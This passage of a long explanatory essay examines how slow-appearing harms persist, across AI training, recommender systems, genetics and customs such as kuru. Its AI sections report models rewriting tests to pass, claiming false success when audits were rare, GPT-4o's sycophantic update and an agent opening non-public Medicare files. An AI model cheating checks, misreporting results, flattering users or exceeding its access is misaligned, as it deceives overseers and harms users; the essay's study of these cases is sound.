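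The student models in the chess experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the finished text. Developers have those probabilities for their own models, but text collected from the web does not include them. Finished text was enough to pass on a simpler skill, as one model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions.

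Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all these students, so their results do not answer Nief and colleagues' objection. The kind of data may also matter. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that answers to maths problems alone passed on little of a teacher's preference for a favourite animal, plausibly because such answers leave little freedom in what to write. Subliminal learning looks like a real effect, but its importance in full-scale training is not yet known.

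### Cheating that survives a quality check

A behaviour may pass to the next model without hidden signals, because ordinary quality checks let some bad examples through. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one program file and the test for the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that any answer passed.

The teacher was o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept only those of its 16,000 attempts that passed the test, as developers commonly do. Of the 15,599 that remained, fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were cheats. The filter could not remove these because they had passed the test.

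Students fine-tuned on these examples hardly cheated at first, so a developer who checked them then would have seen little wrong. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which again rewarded passing the test. Cheating appeared within about 100 steps in the susceptible models, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Without the teacher's examples, Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, and only two of the eight models tested that way did. Llama3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after training on the examples.

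The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, as its teacher had done. A smaller Qwen model that discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target to match an answer it could compute.

In the growth model's terms, the teacher's examples supplied the starting share and the faulty reward supplied *b*. In most of the models, neither had much effect alone. A successor can therefore inherit a behaviour that hardly shows until the next round of training rewards it. A larger share of cheats among the examples speeds this up. Three small models, each given 2,000 examples, all began to cheat sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were.

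Removing every successful cheat from the training data may not stop a student model from learning to cheat. Forethought describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model to look for ways to cheat, then trained a student only on the reasoning from attempts in which the teacher did not cheat. The student still inherited the tendency, perhaps because the teacher had considered cheating in that reasoning.

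IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports related results from four training games with deliberate loopholes. In one, models graded their own answers, and when audits were rare they learned to claim success whether or not they had succeeded. Fine-tuning a student model on the outputs of a model that had learned to cheat made the student cheat more often. Pin-Yu Chen, who led the research, worries that such "bad genes" could pass to future generations of models.

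None of these experiments involved delayed harm. Khalifa and colleagues could recognise each cheat at once because they could check the arithmetic. If the harm took months to appear, the bad examples would pass the same filter, and there would be no correct answer to compare them with.

### Why developers keep a behaviour

The routes described so far don't require anyone to want the behaviour to continue. Forethought calls this kind of persistence "direct inertia" when it happens through training data or public text, and describes three other kinds of inertia that depend on people. Its main claim is that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence much more capable later models, even though it may not suit them.

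Rewriting a model specification, the document that says how a company's models should behave, is hard because it means reopening an agreement among many teams and perhaps rebuilding a training pipeline. The existing specification also has an advantage over a new one, because billions of conversations have exposed many of its faults. Users grow attached to a model's manner, which made GPT-4o hard for OpenAI to drop, and other companies' software comes to depend on what models will refuse to do. Public expectations can also hold a behaviour in place. A company that made its chatbot partisan would face protest if people were used to politically impartial ones.

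A specification's use in billions of conversations is weak evidence that it will not cause late harms. Those conversations quickly expose faults that users can see at the time. But if a harm takes two years to appear, a year-old specification looks safe whether or not it will cause that harm. A better replacement would look riskier simply because it was new.

Several things reduce this inertia. A developer can write training data to counter a specific behaviour, so Forethought expects behaviours that are easy to notice and define to be fairly easy to change. The goblins mostly fit this, although GPT-5.5 came too soon for the full remedy. Users and outside software can hold back changes only to existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may not exist yet. If more companies trained leading models, behaviour would vary more. AI systems might also help to rewrite specifications, though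 Forethought doubts that this would make rewriting them easy if capabilities were rising very rapidly.

General attitudes and goals would probably be harder to change than a verbal tic. Forethought says it is unsure how strong most of these forces are, and it relies more on reasoning than on measurement. Its most convincing point seems to be that large organisations prefer small changes. Public expectations are less of a concern here, because they mainly protect behaviour that people know about and approve of.

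Forethought advises developers to prepare alternative specifications and training data in advance. It also advises particular care with new features that raise unsettled questions about how models should behave, such as how an agent should treat people other than its user. When a default's harms appear late, users and software may already depend on it.

### Whether good behaviour persists

Good behaviour can pass from model to model by the same routes. In a 2026 OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested how well such behaviour spreads to new situations and resists attempts to undo it. They generated conversations that called for 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and care over irreversible risks, in 12 fields including health and law. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement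 learning data, and the other 95% was standard data. A comparison model used the same amount of computing on standard data alone.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. On a test of problematic emotional reliance, a harm that would usually build up slowly, it scored 1.000 against 0.825.

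The improvement depended on rewarding the beneficial traits, which raised the model's results on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model showed no significant improvement on any of the ten.

To test persistence, the researchers instructed the trait-trained model and a comparison model to behave like a bad medical adviser. The trait-trained model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. In another test, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the 0.35 lost by a model without the trait training. But the damage spread much less to the trait-trained model's other behaviour. Its score on a general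 test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model.

The other model in the fine-tuning test had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from extensive reinforcement learning in general, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. That would be worse, because training on early ratings could then entrench a behaviour whose harm comes late in the same way. In the growth model, *c* would be smaller and correction slower.

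The study also did not train a successor on the improved model's outputs, so it does not show whether the traits would survive into another generation. In Dubiński and colleagues' work, the student models always fell short of their teachers. If that is typical, traits of every kind fade as they pass from model to model, unless a reward strengthens them again each time. People's ratings provide that reward for behaviour that pleases them at once, but not for caution whose benefits appear two years later, so a developer who wants to keep such caution has to reward it deliberately in every new model.

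## Recorded delays in recommender systems, chatbots and agents

Internet companies were choosing designs by their early results long before chatbots, and a few have run product tests long enough to see the results change. The harms in these tests were mild, mostly users getting tired of adverts. But the companies assigned users to groups at random and kept them there for months, so the timing of the harms is clearer than in the more serious cases, where the dates come from leaked documents, lawsuits and company statements.

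### Tests that ran for months

Pandora, an American music service, funded its free version with audio adverts. Between June 2014 and April 2016, it randomly assigned listeners to nine advert schedules and kept each person on the same one for up to 21 months. Each of these groups had about 1.8 million listeners, and a control group of 18 million kept the normal schedule. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million people.

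Pandora's schedules allowed 3 to 12 adverts an hour. The lightest group heard 2.7 an hour and the heaviest 5.0, because Pandora often had no suitable advert to play and changed the schedule only in its mobile apps.

At first, 10% more adverts cut listening time by about 0.2%. The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months, and by the end the same increase cut listening time by 0.7%. In the final month, each extra advert per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1%. A test of a month or two could have put the effect at a third of its eventual size.

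A short test would also have had trouble detecting a difference. By the earlier rule of thumb, and given the spread of listening times in the final month, comparing the lightest and heaviest advert schedules takes about 75,000 listeners in each group. If the difference is a third as large, it takes nine times as many, about 680,000. A smaller company that ran the same test for a month could easily have concluded that listeners didn't mind the adverts.

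Some of the affected people had stopped giving feedback. About 40% of the fall in listening came from people who did not use Pandora in the final month, another 42% from people who listened on fewer days, and 18% from shorter listening on the days people tuned in. A survey of current listeners would therefore miss many of those who minded most.

Even the full effect might not have changed a commercial decision. If every advert earned the same, 10% more adverts per hour and 0.7% less listening would still mean about 9% more adverts played. In the growth model's terms, *c* can be smaller than *b* even when the late evidence is accurate and complete. However, advertisers would probably pay less for the extra slots, and heavier advertising led more people to buy the advert-free subscription. Under an agreement with Pandora, Goli and colleagues do not discuss what the company should have done.

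Some results also take longer to stabilise than others. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that subscriptions stabilised in less than six months, but listening took more than a year. A six-month test would have been long enough to measure subscriptions correctly, but its result for listening would have been wrong.

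Long tests changed Google's decision about how many adverts to show on its search pages. People who see many poor adverts gradually learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Because this takes months to develop, a short test can make it look as if more adverts bring in more money. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that ads blindness is hard to measure even in a long test. The immediate effect of extra adverts varies with the season and with other changes to the site, and even small variations can hide the slow change in users' habits.

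They first tried ending each test by showing both groups the same page. Any difference that remained had to come from what users had learned during the test. This gave no results until the test was over, so each day they also picked a new group from users who normally saw the ordinary page and showed them the extra adverts for that day only. On day 60, for example, the long-term group and the one-day group see the same page, and if the long-term group clicks less, the earlier weeks of extra adverts are the likely cause.

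Google tracked users by their cookies, the small files that identify a returning browser, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, partly because advert quality predicted how users' behaviour would change.

In ten such comparisons, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, at a shared rate. Suppose that half of the eventual change takes 30 days (an invented figure). A two-week test would then show 28% of the change and a three-month test 88%, so a developer who knows the rate can estimate the full change from the two-week result. For a new kind of harm, nobody knows the rate until somebody has run a long test.

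Google's long studies usually lasted about three months. After they showed strong effects on smartphones, the company cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) reports that both users and the business benefited. It also traces users' tendency to ignore adverts to the quality of the adverts they had already seen or clicked, which suggests that a developer can use advert quality as an early warning.

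*Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the company's data scientists on a similar experience at Facebook, where a test limited some users to a few, highly relevant notifications. Those users visited less at first. The team kept the test going for a year because it suspected that greater satisfaction would eventually increase use. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more. If the team had stopped after a few weeks, it would have gone on sending the extra notifications.

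This is an informal account from the company, so it is weaker evidence than Pandora's results. A cut doesn't always cause an early loss. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram substantially reduced the number of notifications, with no decline in engagement, by sending them only where they were likely to make a difference.

Longer experiments do not always reveal a harm. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* uses nine years of an experiment, begun in 2013, in which Facebook showed a random group of users no adverts in their feeds. Researchers measured how much users valued Facebook by offering them money to deactivate their accounts, and found no significant difference between those who saw adverts and those who did not. This result does not contradict Pandora's, because adverts in a feed are easy to scroll past, whereas an audio advert stops the music.

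### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

Facebook's feed comes from a recommender system, a program that scores the posts a user could see and puts the highest-scoring ones near the top. Rachel Metz reported for CNN Business that in late 2017 the company was worried that people were commenting, liking and resharing less. That December it quickly planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", which it launched early in 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, publicly said the aim was for people to connect more with each other and consume less media in isolation.

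Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe the metric. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. The points did not depend on whether a comment was friendly or furious.

The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved.

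Evidence of harm also came early. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. In March 2019, Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) covered outside figures showing a rise in articles on divisive subjects.

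By April 2019, about 15 months after the change, Facebook's researchers had a fairly specific account of the mechanism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they tried to attack their opponents less harshly but used what worked. That month, a data scientist proposed limiting how widely posts spread among people who neither knew nor followed the original poster.

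Facebook made a narrower change a year later, in the spring of 2020, about 27 months after the launch. The ranking had been boosting posts that it predicted would keep drawing comments and shares as people reshared them, and the company reduced that boost for civic and health information. Staff wanted to extend the change, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not approve it if it reduced interaction by much. On 31 August 2021, about 43 months after the launch, the company said in an update to Meta's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares for political posts.

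The first poor survey results appeared after about six months, and the first partial correction came another 21 months later. The company spent some of that time tracing the cause, but most of the delay after April 2019 came from deciding what to do. It had chosen the metric to stop a fall in engagement, so every proposed correction risked another fall.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports from internal documents that Facebook began in 2017 to count each reaction emoji, including the angry one, as five likes. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook cut the value of all reactions to four likes in 2018, and in 2019 its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts.

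A proposal to reduce the value of the worst reactions began to circulate in July 2019, but Facebook dropped it at the last minute. Later that year, it rejected another proposal to value angry reactions less. In September 2020, 14 months after the first proposal and about three years after the five-point rule began, Facebook set the value of an angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

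The lack of a downside is less surprising given how rare the angry reaction was. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points per reaction and one per like, "angry" would have contributed about two billion points a week, compared with 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from likes. Angry reactions mattered because they were concentrated on the worst posts. A quick experiment with their value set to zero could presumably have settled the question in 2019.

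One of Facebook's other safeguards had hardly worked on the most popular posts. When the system judged a post to be harmful, it could halve the post's score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and half a billion was still enough for the top of the feed. Reducing such a score to 500 would have taken about 21 halvings. A correction that looks substantial may therefore have very little effect where a behaviour has succeeded most.

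It is harder to say how much lasting harm the ranking did. Political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, as its spokesman said. Some of the evidence Hagey and Horwitz cite is also weak. For example, they cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began in late 2017, before the new ranking and just after clashes over Catalan independence.

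Later experiments on engagement ranking have had mixed results. Guess and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days and found that seeing fewer hostile political posts made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

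None of these experiments can measure the effect the Polish party described. If parties and publishers write angrier posts because anger spreads, those posts also reach people with a chronological feed, so both groups in the experiment are exposed to the same angrier politics. Hohnhold and colleagues note a similar limit in their own work, where a test that assigns users at random cannot capture how advertisers and publishers respond.

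### The flattering update of GPT-4o

OpenAI corrected its flattering GPT-4o update much faster, with a correction lag of about five days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

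The new reward based on users' ratings was one of several changes that OpenAI combined after each had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Product tests of each change separately would not have revealed this, and the test of the combined model, which gave favourable results, didn't either.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had no routine pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good ratings, and it went with the ratings. If it had decided otherwise, the flattery would not have reached most users.

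Users liked the model in a small test but disliked it within days of its full release, and the reason is not obvious. OpenAI says its tests lacked the right signals. A thumbs-up rates one answer, and a single compliment is pleasant. People who receive 20 in a row, or compare notes with friends, may notice a pattern that individual ratings don't show. If so, the full release gave OpenAI a different kind of evidence as well as more of it.

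OpenAI removed the update quickly because it hosted the model and still had the old version. It did not have to train the flattery away, as it later had to with the goblins. The flattery was also easy to see, which sped up the removal. The update could also encourage impulsive decisions and reinforce negative emotions, and nobody has measured what happened to users who acted on its advice that weekend. OpenAI now says it will block a release over such problems even when product tests look good.

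### Emotional reliance

The rollback restored an earlier GPT-4o, which many people used for companionship and personal advice. Emotional reliance on a chatbot develops over weeks or months, and each conversation can look kind and earn a good rating. OpenAI had identified this risk in August 2024, three months after it launched GPT-4o. In its account of the April update, the company said its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

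The first large trial appeared in March 2025. Cathy Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialised less with other people.

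That finding does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study, but they also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether these changes would have happened anyway.

The trial was also small for its purpose. It had about 327 people for each of the text and voice versions, so by the rule of thumb, the smallest difference it could detect between two versions was around 0.22 standard deviations. A chatbot that seriously harmed one user in a hundred would hardly change the average.

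Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to a causal test in December 2025, with randomised trials of about 3,500 people that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but their attachment and their intention to seek such company again grew. A month of frequent use had no detectable benefit for their mental or social health. The trials are good evidence that a chatbot's manner can create attachment, but weaker evidence of harm, since the participants did not get measurably worse.

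It also suggests that ratings of enjoyment would begin to count against the behaviour within a month, but a developer who selected for return visits would probably keep strengthening it.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April sued OpenAI, claiming that months of conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that the boy had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against the company followed in November.

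Such cases can reveal a harm that an average hides, but they are a poor way to estimate how common it is. With hundreds of millions of users, some will be in crisis whether or not the chatbot makes anything worse. The transcripts show what the chatbot wrote to one person, but nothing shows what that person would have done without it.

OpenAI changed the product before the causal question was settled. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. In October, it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or around 1.2 million of 800 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That month it also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, 17 months after the launch of GPT-4o and seven months after the trial with MIT.

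Users resisted the removal of the model itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, many complained that they had lost a companion, and the company restored it to paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after the model's launch, and some users protested again. The complaints show that users were attached to the model, but it may have helped them. If the behaviour is harmful, it would be slow to correct because the people most affected by it are also the most likely to ask for it back.

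GPT-4o's retirement is not clear evidence of a correction either. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so it had ordinary reasons to stop running it. Attribution has taken the longest in this case and is still unfinished.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

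The intrusion was complete as soon as the agent opened the files, so harm latency was practically zero. Discovery took between one and three months, depending on the exact dates, and notifying the government took up to two months more. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with its permissions could in principle have raised an alarm within minutes. A store, by contrast, cannot detect a buyer's disappointment before the television arrives, however good its monitoring.

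The incident shows that an agent's action can leave an exact record and still go unnoticed by its operator for weeks. A single incident doesn't show how often agents take such actions, or whether earlier feedback had rewarded this one.

### The delays compared

The timelines in the table start from different events, such as a launch or the beginning of a test, so they are more useful for identifying which stage was slow than for ranking the cases.

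| Case | Slowest stage | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's search adverts | Harm latency, then removal | Studies of about 3 months; 2 years to halve mobile adverts |
| Pandora's audio adverts | Harm latency | 12 to 15 months until the effect levelled off |
| Facebook's notifications | Harm latency | About a year until fewer notifications meant more use |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Decision | About 6 months to poor surveys, 27 to a partial change, 43 to wider tests |
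| Facebook's angry reaction | Decision | About 2 years to confirm the harm, 3 to remove the signal |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | None was long | 3 days to detect, about 5 to remove |
| Emotional reliance on GPT-4o | Attribution | From launch: 10 months to the first large trial, 17 to routine tests, 21 to retirement |
| Agent in the Medicare portal | Detection | 1 to 3 months to discover, up to 2 more to notify |

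## Late harms under genetic and cultural selection

The slowest correction in those records took about three and a half years, but genes and customs that do harm late have lasted for centuries. Biologists can calculate how strongly natural selection acts against harm at each age.

### Why selection weakens with age

Natural selection makes a gene more common if its carriers leave more offspring. A harm that strikes before an animal has bred prevents all its offspring, while a later one prevents only those it would still have had. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had already remarked that selection does not act against genes that take effect after the reproductive period. In a 1952 essay, the biologist Peter Medawar showed that selection would weaken with age even in creatures that never stop breeding. *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* (Giaimo, 2021)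 reconstructs the argument.

Medawar imagined a stock of test tubes that do not wear out but sometimes break and have to be replaced. Old and new tubes contribute equally to the next generation. If 10% break each month, only about 8% of the stock is more than two years old, so a fault that appears at two years can affect at most that share of the stock's reproduction.

Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, put this into a general formula. With a sum in place of the integral that Giaimo gives, the sensitivity of fitness to death at age *a* is

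s(a) = −(1/T) · Σ e^(−rx) · l(x) · m(x), over all ages *x* from *a* onwards

Here l(x) is the chance of surviving from birth to age *x*, m(x) is the average number of offspring at that age, *T* is the generation time, and *r* is the growth rate of the population. The factor e^(−rx) makes later births count for less, because a birth adds a smaller fraction to a population that has grown in the meantime. In training, γ similarly makes later rewards count for less. The sum is zero after the last birth, unless older animals help their relatives survive or breed.

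The table applies the formula to an invented animal that breeds once a year from age two to age ten and has an 80% chance of surviving each year. It gives the loss from dying just before breeding at each age, as a percentage of the loss from dying before breeding at all.

| Age at death | Stable population | Population growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or younger | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 58% | 50% |
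| 6 | 32% | 24% |
| 8 | 15% | 10% |
| 10 | 4% | 2% |
| 11 or older | 0% | 0% |

All deaths before the first breeding season cost the same, so the theory cannot explain especially high death rates among infants, as Hamilton acknowledged.

He also concluded that no conceivable organism could escape the decline, which would make ageing inevitable. That claim is less secure because, as Giaimo notes, other reasonable measures of the strength of selection do not always fall with age.

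*Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* explains why Hamilton's formula does not predict that animals in more dangerous places age faster. A common extension of the theory says they should, because fewer of them live long enough for late faults to matter. If a new danger kills animals of all ages at the same rate, fewer reach each age, but the population also grows more slowly, so later births count for more and the two effects cancel exactly. The right-hand column of the table would stay the same if a new predator cut yearly survival from 80% to 73% and stopped the population from growing.

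### Genes that help early and harm late

Medawar's argument explains why selection may fail to remove a gene that only does harm. The evolutionary biologist George Williams (1957) argued that selection can spread a harmful gene if it also does some good earlier in life. This combination of early benefit and later harm is now called antagonistic pleiotropy.

In the stable population above, births at ages two and three make up 42% of the total. A gene that raised births at those ages by 10% would therefore add 4.2% to its carriers' expected offspring. If it also killed every carrier still alive just before breeding at age ten, those deaths would reduce expected offspring by 3.9%. The gene would still spread. In the growing population, the gain would be 5.0% and the loss only 2.3%.

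The imbalance can be much larger in real species. *Age, stage and senescence in plants* reports that the strength of selection can differ between ages by many orders of magnitude, so a very small early gain can outweigh a severe late harm.

Genetic selection is also slow. In a haploid organism, which has one copy of each gene, the odds of a variant with a 1% advantage grow by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and its frequency follows the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier model. To go from 1% to 99% of the population, the odds must rise 9,801-fold, which takes about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. The gene that kills at age ten has a net advantage of 0.28% in the stable population, so the same rise would take roughly 3,300 generations. In the growing population it would take about 340.

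Selection takes even longer to remove a late harm. If a variant adds one percentage point to the risk of dying just before breeding at age two, it reduces expected births by 1%. The same added risk at age ten reduces them by only 0.04%, and selection would need about 24,000 generations to lower that variant's frequency from 99% to 1%.

With selection this weak, chance largely determines what happens in a small population. By a standard formula from population genetics, a new mutation with the late effect would eventually take over a population of 1,000 about two-thirds as often as a mutation with no effect. A mutation with the early effect would practically never do so. Over a long time, many slightly harmful late-acting mutations could spread to the whole population in this way, even if none had an early benefit.

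### Huntington's disease

Medawar's example was Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that causes involuntary movements and mental decline. One faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause it, so each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting it. *RNAi mechanisms in Huntington’s disease therapy* reports that the disease affects 7 in 100,000 people of European ancestry and that patients usually die 20 years after diagnosis. Symptoms typically begin between the ages of 30 and 45, by which time many carriers have already had children.

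The fault is a short stretch of DNA that repeats too many times. The number of repeats can increase between parent and child, so a parent with slightly too few to fall ill can have a child who does. New cases keep arising this way, so the disease can persist without any benefit to its carriers. Suppose one birth in a million brings a new carrier. If carriers had no children, there would be one carrier per million people. If they had only 2% fewer children because of the disease, carriers would accumulate to 50 per million, the level at which losses match new arrivals.

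Some researchers think that the gene also has an early benefit. *Antagonistic pleiotropy as a widespread mechanism* describes a Canadian study that compared 157 patients with 170 unaffected relatives. The patients had 39% more children than their unaffected siblings, but only 18% more than unrelated people of the same age and sex. These figures imply that the siblings had about 15% fewer children than the unrelated group, so part of the patients' apparent advantage may come from the siblings' small families. Some siblings may have known about the disease and decided against having children.

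The Canadian study predicted that, if the advantage lasted, the gene could double in frequency in as little as 150 years. At that rate the gene, which is still rare, would have been about a thousand times rarer 1,500 years ago. If an advantage of that size exists, it has probably not lasted long.

The review of therapies mentioned above finds no evidence that people with the disease have more children, although it accepts that they may get less cancer. However, according to *Conserved Pathways, Divergent Outcomes*, mice engineered to carry 50 repeats developed signs of the disease but also bred more successfully and lived longer than ordinary mice. This makes an early benefit biologically plausible, but it is weak evidence about human families. Huntington's disease is a good example of a late harm that selection has failed to remove, but it is doubtful that selection helped spread it.

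Medawar thought that selection could also change when a harm occurs. If the age of onset of an inherited disease varies and children inherit the variation, carriers who fall ill later will have more children, so selection will gradually delay the disease without removing it. According to Giaimo, later research suggests that selection for later onset is usually too weak to matter much. One likely reason is that a gene that postpones Huntington's disease helps only the few people who also carry the faulty repeat.

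Selection on human genes may be somewhat stronger in later life than the simplest version of the theory implies. *Androgen receptor polyglutamine repeat number* points out that late-onset diseases begin early in some people, and that a parent's or grandparent's illness can affect the survival and reproduction of relatives. For example, a grandmother who dies at 60 would not have had more children, but her grandchildren may get less food and care without her.

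### Copying successful people and copying the majority

People learn skills and customs from one another, so a custom can spread among unrelated people. In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted mathematical models of genetic change to study this. They distinguished several biases in whom people copy, including a preference for people who seem successful or prestigious and a tendency to follow the majority.

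Copying successful people works well when a practice's results appear before other people copy it. But suppose a new way of preparing food saves an hour a day and causes illness after 15 years. Each household using it teaches two others every five years, so the number of users triples in that time. When the first household falls ill, 27 households use the method, and the other 26 are still healthy and saving an hour a day. As long as the method keeps spreading at that rate, only about one household in 27 will have used it for 15 years. Late harms are hard to see in a fast-spreading practice for the same reason that late births count for little in a growing population.

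A cautious learner could copy only old, healthy people. This would give the learner some evidence about late harms, but old people have many habits, and the learner cannot tell which ones kept them healthy.

Copying the majority can protect a harmful practice once it is common. In a simple version of Boyd and Richerson's model, a practice's share *p* changes in each round of learning to

p′ = p + D · p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

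where *D* measures how strongly people favour the majority. At D = 0.2, a practice that 80% of people follow rises to about 82%, while one that 20% follow falls to about 18%. If a harm becomes apparent only after the practice has reached 80%, the evidence must persuade about 2.4% of the followers to give it up in every round just to stop it from growing. The same bias also protects useful practices from individual mistakes, so it isn't simply a fault in human learning.

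### Kuru

Kuru is a fatal brain disease that spread among the Fore people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. People caught it from an infectious protein, or prion, when they ate dead relatives at funerals. The disease begins with trembling and loss of balance, and *The Prion Basis of Progressive Neurodegenerative Disorders* reports that death usually follows within months. But decades can pass between infection and the first symptoms. Anthropologists' investigations suggest the epidemic began between 1900 and 1920.

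The Fore valued the practice highly. *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* describes it as an act of love that helped to free the dead person's spirit. People had an immediate reason to take part, and those who did would see the other mourners stay healthy for years.

*Kuru, the First Human Prion Disease* reports that by the 1940s and 1950s the death rate approached 35 per 1,000 in some villages. Most victims were women and children, and among the South Fore there were 1.67 men for every woman, while a neighbouring people without the disease had equal numbers. The Fore could see that something was killing women, but the cause was much harder to identify, and many attributed the deaths to sorcery.

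*Kuru* notes that many of the surrounding peoples also ate their dead but never developed kuru. The custom was dangerous only where the prion was present, so someone who compared groups across the region would have found plenty of misleading evidence that it was safe.

Australian patrol officers suppressed cannibalism during the 1950s, before anyone had shown that it spread kuru. *A clinical study of kuru patients with long incubation periods* describes the ban as one of their first acts of control in the area. Mathews (2008), in *The changing face of kuru*, reports that most transmission had stopped by 1957, when the research programme was only beginning, and that the research played almost no part in ending the epidemic. Between 1961 and 1963, after the practice had ended, anthropologists collected detailed evidence that it had spread the disease, according to *Understanding kuru*.

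People continued to fall ill for another half-century. The few who fell ill in the twenty-first century had almost certainly been infected as children before 1960, which implies incubation periods of more than 40 years. An early calculation based on pairs of affected brothers had put the longest incubation period at only 10 to 14 years. Estimates made during an epidemic tend to be too short because the people with the longest incubation periods have not fallen ill yet.

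Kuru shows that a custom can persist for decades while it kills a large part of a community, but not how long the Fore would have kept the custom if the officers had not come. The Fore might eventually have found the cause, or the loss of so many women might have broken up the worst-affected villages.

### Bitter manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. A large dose of cyanide causes vomiting and dizziness within hours, while smaller doses over several years can lead to goitre, nerve damage and paralysis.

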